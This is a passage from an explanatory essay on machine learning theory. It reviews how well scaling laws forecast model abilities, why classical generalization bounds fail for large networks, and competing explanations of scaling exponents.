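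A sharp change can still be predictable. For a ten-token answer, a forecaster could estimate the larger model's accuracy per token and raise it to the tenth power to predict the leap. But small errors in the estimate matter more as answers get longer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a forecast of 0.99 per token implies that 37% of answers will be fully correct. If the true figure is 0.98, only 13% will be. Forecasting success on long pieces of work, such as programs and proofs, therefore requires a much more precise estimate. The assumption that errors are independent is also least believable for long work, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

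### How good the forecasts are

Many researchers have tried to predict a larger model's test scores from its pretraining loss, usually by fitting a curve that links the two in small models and extending it to the loss expected of the larger one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

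Small choices also changed the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and then fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which offered more answer choices. The text on which researchers measured the loss mattered too. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on web text, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on a sentence-completion test, but C4 looked clearly better when they measured the loss on computer code.

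The 39% is the share of tests that scaled predictably, so it doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable in principle. Some irregular results have ordinary causes. For example, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, and the trend was clearer over a wider range. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

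Two of them later reported a more hopeful result about small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law, with 64 a rough one, and only with 256 an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore caused some of the irregularity that researchers had blamed on small models. However, these curves predict loss, not abilities, and even with good tuning, small errors grew when the researchers extended the curves.

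The 2026 paper relies on an experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) to link loss to ability. They found that models trained on the same data and reaching the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Loss is therefore a good guide to a model's abilities once someone has tested another model at that loss, but it can't be used to predict abilities at a loss no model has reached.

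The finding also doesn't help a buyer choose between models trained on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Ranking them by their loss on general web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also cites earlier work in which models with nearly the same loss differed substantially in ability, so the link between loss and ability may be looser than the 2025 experiment suggests.

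Patel and colleagues' own method gives the model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and measures how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict parts of its solution well, so these measurements start improving before the test score does. The researchers combined 80 of these measurements into a ranking formula, using some models' scores on four of the tests. When they applied the formula to the two tests they had left out, the correlation rose to 0.81.

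They also made numerical forecasts for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used results from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Forecasts from their measurements were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for those from loss and 5.5 for those from compute.

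| Test | Error using expert solutions | Error using loss | Error using compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

An average error of 2.4 points would be good enough for many decisions, but the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable to the best alternative on the rest, which is generous for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. They also forecast only an 18-fold extension of a single model's training run. That is much easier than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which drew on models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. None of the ten was a hard reasoning test, where a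 sudden rise from zero would matter most.

Predicting which of two datasets is better is easier than predicting a model's score. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats these as separate goals, because a small model can show which dataset is better without showing how well a large model will do. Patel and colleagues tried to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best billion-parameter model. Using small models that took about one hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the larger ones, they ranked more than 85% of the pairs correctly. Developers face this kind of choice all the time, and Patel and colleagues made their predictions without a theory of why one text is better than another.

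### Missing theory or poor measurement?

Poor measurement explains much of the original evidence for sudden jumps in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues made GPT-3's leap in arithmetic disappear by scoring the same outputs differently. Larger tests, partial credit, careful tuning and several random seeds would probably remove many other surprises. These are the kind of better experimental practices that Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017, and they don't require a theory of deep learning.

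Yet no one has been able to predict from measurements alone which of the 46 tests would follow a regular curve. Lourie and colleagues say that a theory of why scaling is predictable should explain the cases in which it isn't. The work on attention patterns is a start, because it links a jump in the score to an identifiable change inside the network. Another proposal is that networks learn many small skills one by one, which might explain why an ability that needs several of them appears late.

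*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) suggests a stricter standard for emergence, borrowed from the study of complex systems. In that field, emergence means that a system has reorganized so that a new, often simpler description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Test scores can't establish this, whether they jump or rise smoothly. Researchers would have to find the new description, which is a theoretical task.

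Researchers can also only forecast abilities they have thought of. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions on a varied set of measures beforehand, which would make the strong scaling hypothesis testable for known abilities. But Wei and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks a language model can perform, and developers can't extrapolate performance on a task without a test for it. Forecasts of exam scores also wouldn't reveal misbehaviour that appears unexpectedly after fine-tuning.

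## Why did classical learning theory fail for large networks, and what did theorists do next?

Scaling laws and forecasts of test scores assume that a trained network will do reasonably well on unseen data. Mathematicians developed statistical learning theory in the decades before deep learning took off to explain when a learning program can do this. Its theorems apply to large networks, but the upper limits they give for a network's error are usually above 100%.

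### How a generalization bound works

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest one works like an opinion poll. Suppose someone settles on a rule for telling cats from dogs and then tests it on n randomly chosen pictures. The error rate on those pictures estimates the error rate on all pictures, and the chance that it is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

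A learning program takes a bigger risk. It searches through many rules and keeps one that did well on the training pictures, so it may keep a bad rule that got lucky. With M rules to choose from, the chance that any of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting that chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

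which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a program with 1,000 yes-or-no settings, so that M is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, is trained on 50,000 pictures. With δ at 5%, the square root is 0.083, so the test error is at most 8.3 percentage points above the training error, which is a useful guarantee. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, trained on the same pictures, the square root is about 19. The theorem then limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points, which tells us nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. At 32 bits per parameter, the bound becomes vacuous once the network has more than about one parameter for every 11 examples, and deep networks often have many more than that.

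Counting rules is crude because many parameter settings produce almost the same rule, so theorists replaced ln M with better measures of complexity. One of these, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a page can split the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but no set of four points can be split in every way, so lines have a VC dimension of 3.

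Rademacher complexity measures how well the rules can match coin flips. Give each example xᵢ a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, find the rule h that agrees with the labels best, and average over many sets of flips:

R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If R is near 0, no rule can do much better than chance on random labels. If R is 1, every possible set of labels has some rule that fits it perfectly, and the resulting bound is vacuous.

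### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a version of the coin-flip test on real networks. Their co-author Benjamin Recht gave the alchemy talk with Rahimi a year later. The team replaced every training label with a random one in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 categories. They then trained standard networks without changing the learning rate or any other setting. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

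| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

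The networks memorized labels that had nothing to do with the pictures, and training took only a small constant factor longer than usual. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly when random noise replaced the pictures.

The small Inception network matched every training label, whether the labels were true or random. The gap between its training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The network and the training method were the same in both cases, so a bound calculated only from them has to cover both gaps and can't be lower than 90 points. This ruled out the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of the whole network as explanations for the 14-point gap.

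The textbook remedy for too many parameters is regularization, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, for example by penalizing large parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped but was not essential. Without it, the small Inception network's test accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.8%. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but the result was still far better than guessing.

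In the experiment, networks trained on random labels made almost no training errors. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this counts against the idea that training reaches only simple rules, even when the network can represent many complicated ones. If training could reach only simple rules, the networks would have made many training errors on the random labels.

Memorizing also takes fewer parameters than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each example. That is about 102,000 weights for CIFAR-10. Their construction reduces each picture to a single number and gives it a unit that switches on only for numbers above a point just below that picture's number. One can then set the units' output weights in order, from the lowest number to the highest,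 so that each unit corrects the output for its picture without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

### Bounds that grew with more data

The experiment did not rule out bounds that depend on what a network has learned from particular data. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, recounts in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) that several groups tried to develop such bounds. They used the size of the trained weights and the margin, which is the gap between the score for the right answer and the score for the runner-up. Networks trained on true labels tended to have smaller weights and larger margins than networks that had memorized random labels, so their bounds were lower.

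Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds changed with more data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by 63% but made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large.

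The bounds grew because the trained weights moved further from their starting values as the data increased. The older bounds based on parameter counts do shrink with more data, but they are roughly the depth times the width divided by √m, where m is the number of training examples. For this network, they would drop below 100% only after about 26 million examples. Nagarajan and Kolter updated the network after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

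They traced the problem to uniform convergence, the proof method behind nearly all these bounds. Such a proof shows that, for all but a small fraction of possible training sets, the training error is close to the true error for every rule in a class at once. The simple bound above does this for all M rules. Theorists can shrink the class to the rules that training produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case where even the smallest possible class gives a useless bound.

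In their example, each input has a signal, which reveals the correct label, and many more values that are pure noise. A linear classifier takes one step of gradient descent, which adds the training examples together, including their noise. The table shows how much the signal and the noise each add to the classifier's score. Positive numbers favour the correct label.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
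|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | +4 | about +32 | about +36 |
| New example | +4 | about 0 | about +4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | +4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier has memorized the training noise, which does no harm on new examples because their noise is unrelated. It classifies nearly every new example correctly but misclassifies every training example once its noise is reversed. The noise is equally likely to point either way, so the reversed training set is as probable as the original. A uniform guarantee can exclude a few unlucky training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own reversed set. The guarantee must therefore cover a classifier with almost no true error and 100% error on some training set, which makes the bound almost 100%.

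Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a real network with 100,000 hidden units. It had to tell whether points in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.1. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, it got all of the moved points wrong. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny bulges around the training points.

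Chan calls Nagarajan and Kolter's paper the "final nail in the coffin" for uniform convergence, but it proves less than that. It constructs examples where the method fails, which doesn't show that the method fails for every network people use. The proof also concerns bounds on the gap between training error and true error in both directions. In the reversed set, the training error is much higher than the true error, whereas people worry about the opposite. Nagarajan and Kolter did show that standard one-directional bounds fail in their examples too, but they left open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization.

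### Overfitting that does no harm

Theorists then asked why memorizing noise so often does no harm, a phenomenon they call benign overfitting. They also studied double descent, in which test error falls as a model gets more parameters, rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. Textbooks had described only the first fall and the rise.

A model with two weights shows why the worst point comes in the middle. Suppose one training example has features (1, 1) and a target of 1.0, and another has features (1, 1.01) and a target of 1.1. The only weights that fit both are −9 and 10, so an error of 0.1 in the second feature of a new example changes the prediction by 1. Now add a third feature, which is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. Many sets of weights fit both examples in this larger model, and the smallest set is about 0.5,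 0.5 and 0.1, so the same error changes the prediction by only 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models, gradient descent started from zero finds by itself the smallest weights that fit the data. They warned that small weights were only part of the explanation for why a model does well on new data. When they preprocessed the MNIST digits before fitting a linear model, the size of the weights rose from 220 to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

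In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this required a new theory. Physicists described double descent in 1989, and LeCun was among those who wrote about it in 1991. Simple models can also overfit benignly. Wilson fits data with a polynomial that includes powers of x up to 150, penalizing higher powers more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the high powers only when the data require them, yet it can also fit pure noise perfectly. He argues that a model needs to prefer simple solutions but doesn't have to exclude complicated ones.

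An old theorem includes such a preference. Before seeing the data, give each rule h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The bound becomes

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If all M rules have equal weight, this matches the earlier formula. But one can give more weight to rules with short descriptions, so that ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the rule. A network with millions of parameters then has a low bound if it compresses to a small file. A network that has memorized random labels will not compress nearly as well, so this bound, unlike the VC dimension, can distinguish it from a network that has learned real labels.

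For a network with no training errors on CIFAR-10, this formula gives an error bound of 20% only if the network can be compressed to about 720 bytes. Related bounds, called PAC-Bayes bounds, need fewer bits because they describe a range of good networks instead of one. Wilson cites a PAC-Bayes bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, with 95% confidence. This is close enough to the error rates of real networks to be informative.

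Nagarajan and Kolter had already raised a problem with this kind of answer. In their linear example, deleting the weights that store the noise leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but they prove that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. They and Wilson can both be right, because his evidence comes from networks that do compress well. His bounds show that classical theory is of some use for large networks. They are less useful as an explanation, because a network must be trained before anyone can measure how far it compresses, and the bounds don't explain why training found a compressible network.

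Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward simple solutions. His best guess is that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones, so training is likely to find one. He cites an experiment that tried random parameters until some fitted the training data, and the results were competitive with ordinary training. Random guessing is too slow for large networks, so such evidence can come only from small problems.

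Scaling has also made the original puzzle less central. The CIFAR-10 networks had more than 20 parameters for each training picture, while Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter. A language model trained on each passage only once is always predicting text it hasn't seen before, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text. The small gap between the two is then easy to explain, but it is harder to explain why both losses fall so far and what the network learns during training.

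### Networks of infinite width

Wilson thinks neural networks do differ from most older methods in how well they learn features, the internal quantities they use to compare inputs. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel. A network trained to estimate the angle can learn features that have similar values for both, whereas many older methods use a measure of similarity fixed in advance.

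The first detailed theory of how very wide networks train left this out. Simon and colleagues explain that a network becomes easier to analyse as its width approaches infinity, if its starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width. Each weight then barely moves during training, but there are so many that the output still changes. For example, if changing any one of a million weights changes the output by 0.001 times as much, and each weight moves by 0.001 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 1.

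Because the movements are so small, a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the starting parameters, and ∇f is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each parameter. Training then depends on a single function, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. Once theorists know the kernel, they can solve the training equations for least-squares problems and calculate the average test error. They can also use this approximation to derive double descent and to see how a network's design affects which functions it learns easily.

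But the kernel depends only on the starting parameters, so the network's measure of similarity and its features stay fixed during training. The theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. It may still be useful for fine-tuning, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the straight-line approximation then.

Theorists restored feature learning by changing how the weights scale with width. If the last layer's weights scale as 1/width instead of 1/√width, the output starts near zero and the other weights have to move much further to fit the data. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment that shows the difference in a finite network. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to match the output of one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions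 used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

Researchers worked out the feature-learning limit for networks with one hidden layer and later extended it to deeper ones. That work produced maximal update parameterization, or muP, the rule for reusing a small network's settings on a large one.

### From guarantees to predictions

By the 2020s many theorists had given up on finding a single measure of complexity that would guarantee good performance for any data. Matus Telgarsky, who helped derive one of the 2017 bounds based on trained weights, listed the search under "glacial progress" in slides from 2024. *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory* describes finding tight bounds of this kind as still an open problem. Language models made the problem harder because the theorems assume independent random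 samples, and passages of text are not independent. Telgarsky also complains that theorists were leaving for applied work, where results come faster and are easier to judge.

Theorists kept much of the mathematics. In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky argues that the classical ideas will always be useful tools. He argues that the negative results consider worst cases, and he prefers to study how simple models and reasonable data work together. Wilson's bounds still use compression, and theorists use the neural tangent kernel as a solvable case to compare with networks that learn features.

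In their learning mechanics programme, Simon and colleagues give up guarantees and try to calculate the average behaviour of real networks from the equations of training. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, each with a parallel in physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear steps | The harmonic oscillator |
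| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide or deep networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of hyperparameters | muP | Scaling analysis |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Different networks learning similar features | Critical phenomena |

Networks simple enough to solve mathematically are the clearest example of what theorists now count as success. One such network has two parameters, f(x) = abx, and is trained on data that follow y = sx. If a and b start out equal and tiny, each grows at a rate roughly proportional to s, so the product ab stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to s. Doubling s, the strength of the pattern, cuts the learning time by about half. Larger networks of this type learn the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and Simon and colleagues show that the calculated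 curves match experiments. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but no single theory covers them yet.

The empirical laws are weaker evidence for a theory, because regular behaviour gives theorists something to explain without showing that they have explained it. The same is true of the similarity between the features that different networks learn.

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Chan writes that the case for some kind of theory is stronger than the case that it would be useful or broad. He complains that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that experimenters already knew. He makes an exception for rules such as muP, but says that people could also derive them from experiments or toy models.

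Chan also objects that the programme is "far less ambitious" than research into what a particular network computes, because learning mechanics offers no hope of identifying the algorithms inside a network or checking them for safety. Simon and colleagues would accept part of this, since they leave such questions mainly to mechanistic interpretability and say that their theory should not aim to describe everything. The lower ambition is also a sensible response to the failure of the bounds, which were meant to cover every case and ended up too loose to use. But a theory of average behaviour would be of limited help to someone worried about one network's rare failures.

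Within days Chan decided that he had been too harsh. After reading more of the work on infinite width, he saw that muP, which he had thought of as mainly one person's achievement, had grown out of years of research by several groups. He now credits the field with cumulative progress and with predictions that experiments have confirmed. His main doubt remains, though. He thinks theorists are still far from explaining why networks with so many parameters generalize or which features they will learn, and that the work on wide networks doesn't answer the questions raised by the random labels and the growing bounds.

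## Can anyone explain why scaling laws hold?

Scaling laws let developers plan large models without a theory of learning, but they also gave theorists something exact to explain, namely why the loss falls as a power law and what sets the exponent. The exponent matters most in practice because it determines how much more scale each further improvement requires, and anyone who knew what sets it might be able to raise it. The theories mostly concern the reducible loss, the part that better training could still remove.

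Most explanations trace the power law to a pattern in the data. Some newer ones trace it to the network. By 2026, the two approaches were giving different values for the same exponent.

### The dimension of the data

Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, and Utkarsh Sharma began their explanation with the geometry of the data. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but a few quantities, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light, account for much of the difference between photographs. If d quantities are enough to specify each photograph, the photographs lie on a d-dimensional surface.

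Suppose a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N regions and fits a flat approximation in each. A region's width is then proportional to N^(−1/d). A flat approximation to a smooth curve is off by roughly the square of the width, and the squared error is the square of that, so

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

With 4 dimensions, doubling the number of parameters halves the reducible loss, while with 40 dimensions, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many parameters. Bahri and colleagues also described a second regime, in which the error comes mainly from the randomness of a finite sample and falls in inverse proportion to the amount of training data.

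The formula explains why the exponents are small, since rich data have many dimensions. But the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for model size implies about 53 dimensions, and the later value of 0.34 implies about 12. Unless someone measures the dimension independently, the formula is consistent with either exponent. It is also unclear what the surface would be for text, which consists of separate tokens. For this reason, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov consider the explanation inapplicable to their own token sequences in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

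### Skills learned in order of frequency

The second explanation suits text better. In any large body of writing, a few words are very common and most are rare. The frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, a power law known as Zipf's law. Michaud and colleagues proposed that the skills and facts a model needs have a similar distribution, and that the model learns the most common ones first.

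A toy example shows how this produces a scaling law. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, describes an imaginary text made up of statements about numbered yes-or-no facts. The answers are coin flips that never change. A model that has seen a fact before knows the answer, and one that hasn't must guess, which costs it one bit of loss. Let the k-th most common fact make up this share of the statements:

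p(k) = A k^(−α), with α greater than 1

After D statements, the model has probably seen every fact for which D × p(k) is at least 1. That covers the facts up to number

K = (AD)^(1/α)

The remaining loss is the combined share of all the rarer facts. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L ≈ A K^(1−α) / (α − 1)

and substituting for K gives

L ∝ D^(−(α−1)/α)

If text is unlimited but the model has room for only N facts, then K = N and the loss falls as N^(−(α−1)). The sharp cutoff at K is a simplification, because the model will see a few rarer facts by luck and miss a few more common ones, but these exceptions don't change the exponent.

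With α = 1.5, the exponent for data is 1/3:

| Statements seen | Facts learned | Remaining loss (bits per statement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 | 0.105 |
| 8,000 | 211 | 0.053 |
| 64,000 | 843 | 0.026 |

When the model trains on eight times as many statements, it learns four times as many facts and its loss halves. It learns each fact in a single step, yet the total loss falls smoothly, so sudden gains on individual tasks are compatible with a smooth scaling law.

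In the theory, both exponents depend only on α, so one determines the other. Using a published estimate from the statistics of text, Dębowski calculates exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.095 and 0.076, which are much smaller and in the opposite order. Hoffmann and colleagues' values of 0.28 and 0.34 are much closer. Their model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 under the theory, close to the 0.28 they measured. But measured exponents vary so much between studies that Dębowski doubts derivations of this kind can account for all of them.

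Nobody has a list of a language model's skills, so their frequencies are hard to check. Dębowski avoids this problem by starting from word frequencies. He proves, under stated assumptions, that Zipf's law leads to a power law for how vocabulary grows with text length, then to one for the text's total unpredictability, and finally to a scaling law. Real language fits the first step only roughly. If α is the exponent in Zipf's law, vocabulary should grow with an exponent of 1/α. Simple measurements on novel-length texts give an α of about 1, which predicts a growth exponent of about 1, but the measured one is about 0.8.

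Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, take a similar approach to model width. Their model predicts each token from only the one before it and is too narrow to represent every token separately. They derive from Zipf's law how its error falls as width increases, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. The model is simple enough to solve exactly, but it leaves out nearly everything that a large language model learns from longer passages.

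### Features packed into too few dimensions

A third explanation concerns how a network fits many features into a limited number of dimensions. A transformer of width m represents its current state as a list of m numbers, which defines an arrow in m dimensions. The network could read every feature of the text, such as "this is French" or "a quotation is open", without error if each feature had its own direction at right angles to the others. But only m directions can all be at right angles, and language models store far more than m features, which researchers call superposition.

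The features then interfere with each other. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is exactly 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued in 2025 that this is why the part of the loss due to limited width falls as 1/m. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore describe the result as robust to many details of the data, including how often different features occur.

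In superposition, the model represents many features imperfectly and geometry sets the exponent, whereas in the skills theory, the model ignores the rare features it has no room for and feature frequencies set the exponent.

### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws require a power law in the data. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the frequencies of the points nor those of the moves follow a power law. They trained two-layer transformers on these sequences to predict the next point.

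The losses still fell as power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times for data. A program that simply counted the moves would have a data exponent of 1, which suggests that the transformers' way of learning also affects the curve.

They also trained two-layer transformers on artificial text of increasing complexity. The simplest text came from a table of which token follows which, and the rest came from small transformers trained on real text.

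| Source of the training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Table of adjacent tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The exponent for model size nearly halved as the text became more like real language, while the exponent for data changed much less. A scaling law therefore doesn't require power laws in the data, but the data can still affect the exponent. The networks were tiny, so the experiment can't show which mechanism dominates in a large model trained on real text.

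### Predicting the exponent from the text

A theory that predicts scaling exponents is stronger than one that only explains exponents already known. In February 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues claimed in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that they could use two measured properties of the text to predict how loss falls as data increases, without adjusting anything to fit the curve.

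One proposed explanation is that more data lets a model use words from further back in the text to predict the next word. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the word "keys" helps to predict "are". Such links get weaker with distance, and in a small sample the weak ones look the same as coincidence.

The first property is how fast the links weaken. For each distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often pairs of tokens occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern falls as n^(−β). The random noise in a sample of D tokens falls as D^(−1/2), so a model can detect links only up to a distance of about

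n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much the extra distance helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ), where n is the number of earlier tokens a reader knows. If a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, the main source of remaining error is that its reach is limited. The reducible loss is then

(n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of text, using models large enough that only the amount of data limited their performance. The basic GPT-2 model had about 98 million parameters, and the largest one had 600 million.

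| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (weakening of links) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (benefit of distance) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Exponent fitted to the 5 smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Exponent fitted to the 8 smallest datasets | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

The match is good, and the theory correctly predicts a steeper curve for TinyStories. In a more demanding test, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a separate loss curve for each number of earlier tokens, then stretched each curve by the amount that should make them all coincide if the theory is right. The curves nearly coincided. For the LLaMA model on TinyStories, though, they coincided best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

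The prediction depends on training more than "no free parameters" may suggest. Long passages almost never repeat, so nobody can measure γ by counting them. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated it from the losses of their own trained models. Other kinds of model, including one that works by counting, gave similar results, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. But a developer would still have to train at least one good model before making the forecast. The WikiText value also comes from only three points on the curve.

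The test also covered a limited range. Even with the most data, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale.

### One exponent for every large model

Liu and Gore, at MIT, reach a different conclusion in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from June 2026. They argue that all current language models have the same exponents, which depend on the architecture and on general properties of the data, such as the next token often being fairly predictable. In their view, other details of the data and the design change only the coefficients, the constants that set the height of each curve. They borrow the idea from physics, where very different materials can have the same exponents near a phase transition.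 They say their hypothesis needs more verification.

The exponent for training comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. To give one token a probability near 1, the model needs large differences between the scores, so their overall scale, s, has to grow.

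A larger scale separates the best token from a close runner-up. In varied text some predictions are nearly tied, and the share that are too close to separate at scale s is proportional to 1/s. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to 1/s too, and its slope to 1/s². Gradient descent moves at a speed proportional to the slope, so

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ τ^(1/3) and reducible loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

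τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Progress slows because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. If a model reads its text only once, τ is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the exponent for data is also about 1/3.

Liu and colleagues confirmed the calculation on a one-layer network, then examined Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. When they included a constant for the loss that further training can't remove, the fitted exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided. But the scale of the final scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling, which the simple derivation doesn't explain.

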